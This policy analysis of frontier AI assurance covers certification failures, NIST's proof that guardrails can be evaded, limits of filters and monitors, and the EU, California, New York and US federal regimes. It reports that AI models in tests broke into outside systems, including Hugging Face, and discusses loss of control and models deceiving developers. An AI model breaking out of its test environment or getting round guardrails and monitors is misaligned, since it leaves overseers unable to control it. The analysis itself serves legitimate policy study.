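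In a more recent case, the controls may never have existed. In March 2026 the anonymous writer deepdelver, in *Delve* (2026), accused the startup Delve of faking evidence for its customers' security certifications and writing the auditors' conclusions itself. According to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), the accuser also alleged that Delve sent customers to audit firms that approved reports without real scrutiny. Delve disputes the allegations and attributes the similarity of its customers' reports to standard industry templates, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*.

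LiteLLM, an open-source project that connects developers to many AI models, was a Delve customer and displayed its certifications on its website. According to TechNadu's *Delve Provided Certifications for LiteLLM Before Malware Breach*, LiteLLM then suffered a serious supply-chain attack, in which an attacker corrupts software that others rely on. The attack shows how little a visitor can learn from a certification badge, but it doesn't confirm the allegations, because an honestly certified project could have suffered the same attack. If the certifications turn out to be flawed, IANS notes, the companies that relied on them may be liable.

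### NIST's proof about guardrails

Guardrails are the rules, filters and classifiers that stop a model from fulfilling forbidden requests. On June 9, 2026, NIST publicized a mathematical proof about guardrails by Apostol Vassilev, one of its senior scientists, and used it to argue against a "one and done" approach to AI security. If the argument holds, no one should rely for long on a passed assessment of a fixed set of guardrails.

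Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, adapts Gregory Chaitin's 1974 version of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Gödel showed that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true statement. Vassilev's proof runs as follows:

1. Take a policy that forbids certain prompts. There are infinitely many of these, because anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt with harmless text.
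2. Choose a large number *n* and consider the statement "every program that outputs the prompt *x* is longer than *n* bits." Only finitely many programs are that short, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement must therefore be true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.
3. Suppose a checker could prove the statement for at least one of them. A program could then search through all the forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until it found such a case, and output that prompt.
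4. This search program would be short. Apart from a fixed amount of code, it only has to contain the number *n*, which takes about log₂ *n* bits. For an *n* of one million, that is 20 bits.
5. A short program would then output a prompt that, according to the proof it has just found, no short program can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker can't prove any of these true statements.

The unprovable statements are about the lengths of programs, and a guardrail can block a prompt without knowing how long a program must be to output it. Vassilev defines the forbidden prompts as the ones the policy blocks, and the search in step 3 works only if a computer can recognize them. Vassilev concludes that some prompts will evade any policy, and NIST told the public that there will always be a way to make an AI system disregard its rules. The proof doesn't establish this, because no prompt evades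 a filter that blocks every prompt. Such a filter is useless, though, and experience with jailbreaks makes the conclusion a reasonable bet for any useful system.

Vassilev also covers real models, which accept only a limited amount of text at a time. The number of possible prompts is then finite, so a perfect filter exists in principle as a list too long for anyone to write. Vassilev remarks that the Earth lacks the resources to test every possible prompt, which is a better practical argument than the theorem.

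### What filters and monitors can guarantee

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves a related result that applies more directly to filters. If a model can produce any finite text, a filter can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if some algorithm can decide whether an output breaks the policy. Such an algorithm exists for a list of banned phrases, but not for a ban on programs that would do something harmful when run, because it would have to predict the behavior of every possible program. Any filter that catches every harmful program must also block infinitely many harmless ones.

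As Amer and colleagues stress, this sets no minimum error rate for ordinary use. A filter may rarely be wrong about typical requests and still fail against an attacker who searches for its errors. Suppose that one request in 10,000 comes from an attacker who succeeds half the time, and that each success costs $100,000. The expected loss is then at least $5 per request, even if the filter handles every other request correctly. They recommend that policies state the tolerated error rate, the kind of use it applies to and the attacker it assumes. An assessor could test a claim like that, but nobody could verify that a model will never produce harmful content.

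A stronger guarantee is possible for actions. A monitor that checks every action a running program takes, and can block any of them, can perfectly enforce a ban on a fixed list of actions. Catalogs already contain controls of this type, such as blocking network connections by default. This is a point in favor of overlays, at least for harms that someone can list as actions in advance.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, explains why evidence of safety is harder to get than evidence of danger. Seeing a program do something forbidden proves a violation, but no method that relies on finite, checkable evidence can clear every program that will never do it. In Pérez-Acle's simulations of 2.2 million random programs, a test that watched only the first eight steps missed 30% of the unsafe programs among the longest ones, while a test of 128 steps missed none.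 But Pérez-Acle could write a program to fool any checker that was faster than running the program for the full time allowed. A limited test is therefore decent evidence about ordinary programs and poor evidence about one designed to pass it. Random programs are a crude stand-in for AI agents, so the percentages don't apply to agents.

Pérez-Acle advises rule writers to require something a program visibly does, such as publishing a signed record before it acts. Most controls in SP 800-53 work this way, requiring organizations to scan, log or review something. Such controls are easy to assess, but partly because they check for actions, passing them shows little about what a system will never do.

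### The case for continuous monitoring

Based on Vassilev's proof, NIST recommends that teams constantly look for new prompts that defeat the guardrails, that developers keep updating the guardrails to stop those prompts, and that organizations prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds.

The better reason to update guardrails is economic. A prompt that defeated the old rules may fail against the new ones, so the attacker would have to start again. Vassilev's goal is to make finding new exploits cost more than attackers can afford. The proof doesn't show that updating helps, because an updated set of guardrails is still finite and the same theorem would apply to it.

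The date of a pass therefore matters, and assessors should ask how often a developer looks for new attacks and how soon it blocks them. Monitoring is already the last step of NIST's Risk Management Framework, so an overlay could require all of this without a new law. But frequent checks only prevent results from going out of date. If no control addresses the risk, or the control guards against a different threat, even daily checks give false assurance. For instance, the monitoring that NIST describes targets malicious prompts, which did not cause the test intrusions of 2026.

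### Whether anyone reads the scope

A checklist can raise the minimum level of security even if a pass is weak evidence about anything outside the list. The grid expert in the study by Stevens and colleagues had seen during audits that some organizations do only what a standard demands, and they would presumably do less without it. A card industry assessor told the researchers that companies often put off repairs, but then assign one or two people full-time to finish them in the 30 to 40 days before an inspection.

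Defenders can also argue that a certificate doesn't mislead anyone who reads its stated scope. A restaurant's fire inspection, for example, doesn't cover its food. They are right in principle, but there are signs that many customers and officials don't read the scope.

Some people treat certificates as general reassurance. In an online experiment with 202 participants, *The Effects of ISO 27001 Certificate and CSR Performance on Investors' Responses* found that a certificate from an independent body softened investors' reactions to a data breach. The participants came from a crowdsourcing website, so professional buyers may be more careful. But officials and companies make similar mistakes. FedRAMP renamed its approval because many people had misread it. *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* reports that many organizations use AI frameworks as security guides, even though the British and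 European ones have other aims. This claim comes from earlier literature, not from the paper's own audit.

This evidence is indirect because it doesn't measure what buyers think a particular certificate covers. But it is enough to doubt that a scope statement will protect most readers, who may see only a badge. Certificates could state the main remaining risks next to the result, much as SAFE-AI lists residual risks for each threat. That would take little effort and help answer the question Amer and colleagues want policymakers to ask of any safeguard: "What, precisely, is being assured?"

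### Safety frameworks that companies write

Developers of frontier AI increasingly publish their own safety frameworks, and some laws now require them to. In these, a company typically lists the dangerous abilities it will test for, the results that would trigger stronger safeguards, and the safeguards themselves. The frameworks fill part of the gap in the catalogs because they cover what the model can do.

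A framework can give false assurance in the same ways as a certificate. The company usually chooses which abilities to list, runs most of the tests and interprets the results, so it is even less independent than an assessor it has hired. A result can become outdated when the company gives the model better tools. The tests can also miss the situation that matters, as Anthropic's did before the test intrusions.

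When a company announces that a model stayed below its danger threshold, readers know that the tests did not detect a dangerous ability. To judge how much assurance that gives, they also need to know how often the same tests detect such an ability in a model that has one.

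## Regulatory regimes written for frontier AI

Companies first wrote safety frameworks voluntarily. California now requires the largest developers to publish one and follow it. New York will do the same from January 2027, and the European Union imposes related duties on anyone who offers the most capable models there. The US government has no comparable statute, but in June 2026 it forced a developer to withdraw two models.

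### The parts of a regime

These regimes differ a great deal, and it helps to compare them by six parts:

- Coverage threshold: the test that decides which models or companies the rules apply to.
- Duty: what a covered company has to do.
- Acceptable risk: who decides how much of the remaining risk is tolerable.
- Verification: who checks the company's work, and with what access.
- Disclosure: what the company must tell the government or the public.
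- Power to stop or punish: what happens if the company fails.

A control catalog mainly supplies duties, and its assessment procedures supply some verification. The other parts of a regulatory regime have to come from elsewhere. For example, most of the duties in the nuclear cybersecurity rule came from NIST's catalog, and the regulator added the rest.

### The EU AI Act

Most of the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, regulates particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, and adds duties for models with "systemic risk". The Act defines this as risk that comes specifically from the most advanced capabilities and could significantly affect the EU, for instance by harming public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A model can pose such a risk without anyone stealing it or tampering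 with it, so the Act uses a broader idea of harm than FIPS 199, the US federal standard for rating a system's impact.

The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing this threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold because of its test results, number of users or similar evidence. The duties don't depend on revenue, so a small company with a large enough model has the same ones as Google.

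Developers of these models must:

- evaluate the model with standardized methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- track serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

SP 800-53 has many controls for cybersecurity and incident response, but none for evaluating a model's abilities or reducing the systemic risk it poses.

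### The Code of Practice

The EU AI Act describes its duties briefly, and independent experts wrote a Code of Practice to explain how a developer can meet them. The European Commission published the Code in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show the Commission another adequate way of complying. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which applies to models with systemic risk.

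Under that chapter, a developer writes a safety framework and then works through a cycle for each model. It has to consider at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. For each one it gathers evidence, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It compares the result with risk tiers it defined in advance, allowing a safety margin for what the tests may have missed. If the risk is too high, the developer has to add safeguards, or else hold back, restrict or withdraw the model.

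The developer normally also has to bring in independent outside evaluators, unless the model closely resembles one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator. It sends the AI Office a report on the model, generally before release. It has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, and longer for some other harms.

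The chapter's security commitments are much closer to a catalog. Developers have to protect unreleased weights, vet the people who have access to them, and guard against theft by insiders, including the model itself. The Code sets these as objectives and leaves developers some choice of measures. An overlay such as the SL5 standard could specify the measures in detail, and an assessor could test them in the usual way.

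The developer still writes the criteria for acceptable risk, as it does under NIST's Risk Management Framework, but here the European Commission can overrule it. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require further safeguards. It can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were already on the EU market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

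The AI Act leaves a significant gap before release because it applies to models placed on the EU market, and its preamble largely excludes models that a company uses only for internal processes. One of the four Anthropic models that broke into outside systems during tests was for internal research, so the Act would probably not have covered it.

### Why Europe did not adopt ISO/IEC 42001

The EU also had to decide whether it could rely partly on an existing standard. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the AI counterpart of the security standard ISO/IEC 27001. It sets out how an organization should manage its work on AI, and independent auditors certify companies against it.

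The AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, such as résumé screeners, to run a quality management system. A company that follows a harmonized standard, one that the Commission has requested and formally accepted, is legally presumed to comply. The European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, wrote a new standard for this, prEN 18286, instead of adopting ISO/IEC 42001, which had seemed an obvious candidate. They released the draft for public comment in October 2025.

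The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, had explained the general problem in a 2024 brief on harmonized standards. The Act aims to prevent harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, whereas existing international standards mostly help an organization manage risks to its own objectives. The Act also regulates individual products, but a management standard describes the organization that makes them. Finally, the centre wanted requirements precise enough to check.

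Comparing the documents mostly supports these reasons. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, while ISO defines it as the effect of uncertainty. Under ISO/IEC 42001, a company compares its controls with a list in an annex and may omit some if it gives a reason. The Act requires developers of high-risk systems to have certain measures, such as procedures for reporting serious incidents and dealing with authorities. ISO/IEC 42001 does require an organization to assess how an AI system could affect individuals and society, but it lets the organization decide how much of that effect to accept.

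The new standard covers high-risk systems, not general-purpose models, so it's only indirect evidence about frontier AI. Standards bodies chose to start again because an existing management standard had the wrong concept of risk, which is roughly the objection critics make to extending security catalogs. Writing new standards also takes time. CEN and CENELEC missed their original 2025 deadline for the AI Act standards, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules, partly because the standards weren't ready.

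### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill. An analysis for the California State Assembly called SB 53 a very light-touch approach that relies on transparency.

The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, which also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting their affiliates.

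A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

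Three of the framework's requirements go beyond anything in SP 800-53. The company must describe the capability thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk. It must cover its own internal use of models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of its assessments of internal use, by default every three months. This is one point on which California goes further than the EU.

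A published framework is also enforceable. A company that breaks its own framework, or makes a materially misleading statement about following it, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This helps address the problem of controls that exist only on paper, because the framework can be used as evidence against the company. But the company sets its own thresholds, and it may rewrite the framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law requires it to describe its approach to using outside assessors but doesn't require any particular audit.

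The $1 million penalty is small for the companies concerned. For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, it is 0.01% of that revenue, while the EU could fine the same company $300 million. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty, and the law gives nobody the power to block a model.

### What SB 53 takes from existing standards

The framework has to explain how the company incorporates national standards, international standards and industry best practices. A company could include NIST's overlays, and also the SL5 standard, since the framework has to describe how the company protects unreleased weights. The law doesn't specify which standards to use or how far to follow them. But if a company promised in its framework to follow a particular voluntary overlay, the law would require it to keep that promise until it changed the framework.

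SB 53 gives developers a second way to meet its incident-reporting requirements. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least as strict as the state's. A developer can then declare that it will follow that document instead, after which failing to meet the document's standards violates SB 53. In principle, this could make voluntary federal guidance enforceable without action by Congress. The October 2026 practices from NIST, the NSA and CISA would be a possible candidate because they define incidents more broadly than California does.

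California defines a critical safety incident narrowly, as any of four events: unauthorized access to weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, a loss of control that causes death or injury, or a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A frontier developer must report an incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

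On a plain reading of SB 53, Anthropic's four test intrusions don't qualify. Nobody died or was hurt, no one has reported damage anywhere near $1 billion, and Anthropic found no sign that the models had hidden their actions. At least some of the intrusions would probably count as control incidents under the October practices. So although SB 53 names loss of control, it appears to leave out the clearest examples so far.

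OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it after OpenAI's own models hacked Hugging Face (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In October, Anthropic told Governor Newsom that the state should be able to ask a court to block models that pose a serious risk (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models*). The following month, California unveiled proposals that include emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside the labs (Hashim, Irwin and Ford 2026, *Policy can still work on short timelines*), which were still proposals as of early December. How the state applies the existing law also matters, and Ziosi (2026), in the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify*, expects California's choices to have effects well beyond the state.

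### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but objected that it was too vague, and in March 2026 she signed amendments that aligned it with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The final version dropped the third-party audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

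The amending bill, published by the New York State Senate (2026), copies California's definitions of a frontier model, a large frontier developer, catastrophic risk and a critical safety incident almost word for word. The differences mostly concern supervision:

- A developer has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident instead of 15 days. The clock starts when it determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so, which makes it harder to delay the report by delaying the conclusion.
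- The framework has to describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject.
- If a company wants to report on its internal use less often than every three months, the state has to agree. In California the company chooses the schedule.
- A dedicated office in the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers, runs the program and can write rules.

The last of these could matter most. The department has long examined companies, and with rulemaking power it can explain what counts as enough detail without going back to the legislature. In early December 2026, no rule affected developers because the law had not yet started to apply.

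New York also has a requirement that resembles a license. According to PolicyRisk, a large frontier developer can't develop, deploy or run a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement and has paid its share of the office's costs. The office can fine a company $1,000 a day for missing or false statements. But the statement covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, not the model's safety, so a company can meet the requirement even if its model is dangerous. Violations of the main duties carry penalties of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that, according to BillTrack50.

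Both state laws are vulnerable to federal action. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. A Pentagon contract written under section 1513 could therefore displace parts of SB 53 for the developer that signs it.

### Federal action without a statute

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. It required the national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber abilities. They then had to design a framework through which developers could volunteer unreleased models for review (Reddy, 2026, *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*). The government could get access to a covered model for up to 30 days before release.

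The order states that it does not authorize "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, considers the benchmark the more important part, because any future mandatory system would need a way to measure when a model has become dangerous. Just Security points out that the order relies on no statute that would allow compulsory review, and expects courts to block any attempt to impose it.

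Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic restored them on July 1. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published in the legal journal Lawfare, argues that the result is licensing in practice. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework voluntary "in name only".

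Export controls are an awkward way to regulate frontier AI. They normally restrict sending listed goods, software and technical knowledge abroad. Under the "deemed export" rule, sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States also counts as an export, and the June action banned foreigners from using Fable 5, according to the Brennan Center (2026). According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, the legal fit is strained because a chatbot's answers don't exist until someone asks for them, and the Commerce Department had said that potential access alone isn't a release of technology. The department could instead have put the models on its control list, but in May 2025 it rescinded the Biden-era rule containing the category that would have covered model weights.

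The government also applied no published test. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* says that a jailbreak reported by Amazon apparently triggered the action, and criticizes the government for acting after release and without agreed thresholds. However, the government showed that it could act within days, which no other authority in this section has done.

Companies can usually find out in advance whether a regulatory regime covers them. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but didn't publish it, so outsiders don't yet know which models it covers, what a developer has to show to pass, or whether the reviewers rely on any existing standard. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) announced a lawsuit by the nonprofit Protect Democracy to obtain the framework. The public federal material consists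 of the voluntary October practices, NIST's unfinished overlays and the defense provisions in sections 1512 and 1513.

### Bills and proposals

Two bills in Congress would fill the gap in different ways. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers to submit models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to a testing program at the Department of Energy. A developer that released such a model without taking part would face fines of at least $1 million a day. According to Hashim and colleagues, Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, updated in November 2026, would set a federal floor for AI legislation and adds a category of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement, in which AI trains its own more capable successors. Either bill would have to be reintroduced if it doesn't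 pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

Developers have also proposed rules, and the most detailed public proposal may be the *Advanced AI Framework* that Anthropic published in June 2026, mainly for the federal government. It would cover companies that train a model with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. These companies would test models for four risks (biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research), publish a risk report every six months, and engage an outside evaluator to publish a review of that report.

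Anthropic's proposal addresses several weaknesses that FedRAMP's history exposed, using rules that an overlay on a security control catalog could not impose. Evaluators would not be allowed to have a financial interest in the developer, and they would get the unredacted report and access to the most capable models. To stop companies from shopping for a lenient evaluator, the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. It could also fund them, so that they don't depend on the company they examine.

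Anthropic offers options for stopping a model instead of a single recommendation. An agency could act if the required reports were missing, if the evaluator was unqualified or lacked access, or if the assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe. Its remedies would include fines, a ban on releasing further models and, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use. One optional safeguard would stop the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk. The scheme would then depend on how often evaluators catch dangerous models, because the agency couldn't act on a risk they missed. Anthropic prefers limits on the agency, but it has an interest in them because it would be subject to these rules.

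The proposal also calls for a security program that covers the whole development environment and is "scaled to the consequences of compromise". It does not specify a control catalog, so an existing overlay could supply the controls.

| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | US executive branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage threshold | More than 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the Commission | More than 10²⁶ operations; most duties also need $500 million in revenue | Same as California | Unpublished |
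| Main duty | Evaluate the model and reduce systemic risk | Publish and follow a safety framework | Same, plus registration and fees | None; review is officially voluntary |
| Who sets acceptable risk | The company, but the Commission can overrule it | The company | The company | Officials, case by case |
| Verification | Outside evaluators in most cases; the Commission can test | No required audit | No required audit | Government access before release |
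| Disclosure | Reports to the Commission; limited public summaries | Public framework and model reports; incidents within 15 days | Same, but incidents within 72 hours | No published requirement |
| Power to stop or punish | Recall; fines up to 3% of turnover | Fines up to $1 million per violation | Fines up to $1 million, then $3 million | Export controls |

### Whether the thresholds still catch the right models

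The laws in Europe, California and New York all use training compute to decide whom to cover. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Kaplan added that outside estimates of training compute had usually been too high. The disclosure is awkward for California and New York, which set their threshold at 10²⁶.

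Counting the operations used in later training stages could in principle have brought the models over the state threshold. Both state laws count the original training run, in which a model learns to predict text, and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (which rewards the model for doing tasks well) or other material modification. But an Anthropic employee clarified that the company's figure already includes those later stages, according to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The models therefore fall below the threshold even on a full count.

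A company becomes a frontier developer under SB 53 by training a single model above the line, and "most" implies that some Claude models were above it. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on the same post, guessed that these include Mythos and Fable. If any Claude model was above the line, Anthropic remains a large frontier developer, since its revenue is far above $500 million. If it had kept every model below the line, SB 53 wouldn't apply to it at all.

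Even for a covered company, most duties in SB 53 apply only to its frontier models. The framework, transparency reports and incident reports don't have to cover a Claude model trained with 8 × 10²⁵ operations, however capable it is. The law encourages but doesn't require developers to report incidents with such models. The whistleblower protections are an exception because they refer to foundation models in general. They also protect an employee responsible for critical safety incidents at a frontier developer who reports a catastrophic danger from a smaller model.

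Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that relying only on a training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He is probably right, but a lower threshold might not have brought the incident under regulation, because California's definition of an incident would still have excluded most break-ins that hurt nobody.

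The counting rules differ in how they would treat a hypothetical model whose developer trains it on ordinary text, uses other models to generate practice material for it, and finishes with reinforcement learning.

| Stage | Operations | Counted in California and New York | Counted in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training | 6 × 10²⁵ | Yes | Yes |
| Generating synthetic training data | 2 × 10²⁵ | Not mentioned | Yes |
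| Reinforcement learning | 3 × 10²⁵ | Yes | Yes |
| Total | 11 × 10²⁵ | 9 × 10²⁵ | 11 × 10²⁵ |
| Threshold | | 10 × 10²⁵ | 1 × 10²⁵ |

This model falls just short of the threshold in the two states. It exceeds the threshold 11 times over in the EU, which counts activities meant to improve a model before release, including making synthetic data. If the developer later continued training the same model with another 2 × 10²⁵ operations, it would cross the state threshold too. If the developer instead trained a smaller model from scratch on the first one's answers, the count in the states would restart from zero, even though much of the new model's skill came from the old one.

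Most Claude models probably remain covered by EU rules. A model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations would still exceed the EU's 10²⁵ threshold for presumed systemic risk, and the Commission can designate models below that threshold. Anthropic now proposes 10²⁵ for US law as well, though it called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported SB 53. McCandlish thinks the lower threshold may affect Anthropic more than most other developers because Anthropic trains its models more efficiently.

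*David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that a cutoff of 10²⁵ operations could burden smaller developers and help better-funded ones. He noted that this is about 100 times lower than the 10²⁷ operations associated with leading models, though Kaplan's disclosure a few days later weakened that comparison, at least for Claude. The concern about small companies has some force against the EU's rules, which have no revenue test, but much less against Anthropic's proposal, which would cover only companies with large AI revenues or research budgets. A spending test also covers a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell, which SB 53 excludes from most of its duties.

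Lowering the training compute threshold would not fix the underlying problem. Kaplan attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms, so a fixed threshold covers fewer dangerous models each year. Outsiders also can't easily check whether a model is above the threshold, because companies usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons. Regulators learned where Claude stood relative to the threshold because Anthropic chose to publish that information.

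A threshold based on ability would track the danger more closely, and Anthropic acknowledges in its framework that one may eventually make sense. The executive order's classified benchmark is an attempt at such a threshold for cyberattacks. But a company needs to know before an expensive training run whether the law will apply, and nobody can measure a model's abilities until it exists. A test can also miss an ability, and the most dangerous result would be exempting a model that needed oversight. OpenAI's chief scientist has suggested basing development limits on how well a model predicts text, measured before reinforcement learning. Kaplan welcomed the idea but warned that this measure ignores everything a model learns in later stages of training, where it gains many of its practical skills.

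Developers can estimate compute in advance, so it is probably still useful as a first filter, as long as someone can add the models it misses. In the EU, the Commission can add those models and can also change the threshold without new legislation. California's Department of Technology must recommend any updates to the definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. It has to consider whether a developer could know before training begins that a model will be covered and whether outsiders could verify this, but only the legislature can change the threshold.

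## The arguments for extending catalogs and for new regimes

The AI overlays written so far leave most decisions about risk to the organizations that adopt them, and the new AI laws leave most of the detailed safeguards to the companies they cover, so supporters of each approach can point to real gaps in the other. Some of the dispute is only about emphasis, but each side also relies on a claim that the other denies. Writing out the premises makes that claim easier to find.

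### The case for extending the catalogs

The argument for extension runs roughly as follows:

1. Much of the risk from frontier AI is ordinary security risk.
2. Assessors, tools and habits for managing security risk already exist.
3. Organizations can therefore adopt an extended catalog faster than a legislature can build a new regime.
4. Catalog writers can express whatever is new about AI as controls.
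5. The risk tolerance of the organization that operates the system is good enough.

NIST staff made most of this argument when they presented the agency's overlay project in 2025. The SL5 Task Force, which drafted an overlay against model theft, gave similar reasons. Advocates seldom state premise 5, but the argument depends on it because a catalog lets the operator accept whatever risk remains.

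The test intrusions of 2026 give the first premise some support. Anthropic believes that none of its four would have happened if the test environments had had no internet access, and blocking network traffic by default is an old control. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025, gives a broader reason. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue in it that AI will probably spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did, and remain something people can control. The control methods they discuss include auditing, monitoring, fail-safes and least privilege, and SP 800-53 has similar controls for all of them. They also think that defenses against misuse belong mostly outside the model. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't tell a marketer from a fraudster, so email filters and alert recipients have to stop the fraud.

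If they are right, more of the risk is ordinary than critics admit, but much of the work falls to organizations that an overlay for AI developers doesn't cover. A hospital facing attackers who use AI needs good controls of its own, whatever the developer has done.

*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that a gradual impact doesn't show that AI is continuous with past technologies. But it accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy recommendations may be correct, because defenders can't safely slow down while attackers speed up.

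The weak point of premise 1 is the word "much", because a catalog could cover nine tenths of the risks on a list and miss the worst one. Some familiar tools also check the wrong thing. Ee and colleagues, who favor borrowing from cybersecurity, note that static analysis (an automated search of code for errors) would find bugs in the algorithms that train a model but not in the model itself.

Premise 2 is true of security assessors, who know how to examine servers and access rules, but few of them know how to find out what a model can do. In his June 2026 Hyperdimensional essay *What Should Be Done*, the policy analyst Dean Ball argued that auditing AI companies will take technical invention, large amounts of computing power and salaries that governments can't pay. People who can do this work are scarce whichever route a government takes. The existing workforce is therefore a reason to extend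 catalogs for the security part of the job, but it doesn't favor either route for the rest.

Advocates of extension tend to overstate its speed. NIST published the concept paper for its AI overlays in August 2025, a month before California's governor signed SB 53. By late October 2026 the California law was in force, while NIST's project page still listed only the concept paper and an outline. The comparison is slightly too favorable to California, because the governor had vetoed a stricter bill the year before signing SB 53, and the SL5 Task Force drafted its overlay in about a year. An organization that already uses the catalog and wants the extra protection can probably adopt an overlay quickly, but Premise 3 does not cover companies that don't want to adopt one.

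### Writing a control for a dangerous ability

Premise 4 looks like the one most likely to fail, but in a narrow sense it is plainly true. Here is an invented control, in the catalog's usual style:

"The organization tests each model for [abilities] before [events] using [methods], and withholds the model if [result] until [condition]."

An assessor could check whether a company had done this, but the five blanks contain nearly everything people disagree about. If the company fills them in, the control amounts to the company's own safety framework placed in a catalog. The company could list only abilities its models lack, or set a result so extreme that no model would reach it. If NIST fills them in, a standards agency is deciding how dangerous a model may be without any instruction from a legislature to do so, and a company that dislikes the decision can ignore it.

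NIST would also struggle to find good values. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) wrote that tests of dangerous abilities should be, among other things, standardized, independent of the evaluator's discretion, safe to run and strongly indicative of whether the model has the ability. They thought the methods of the time lacked many of these qualities. Tests have improved since, but Anthropic's pre-release checks in 2026 still gave no warning of the intrusions.

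A defender of extension can reply that catalogs have always contained blanks, and that a control forcing a company to write down its limits is better than no control. This is a fair reply, but it implies that the written control determines little until somebody chooses the limits, so the argument depends on premise 5.

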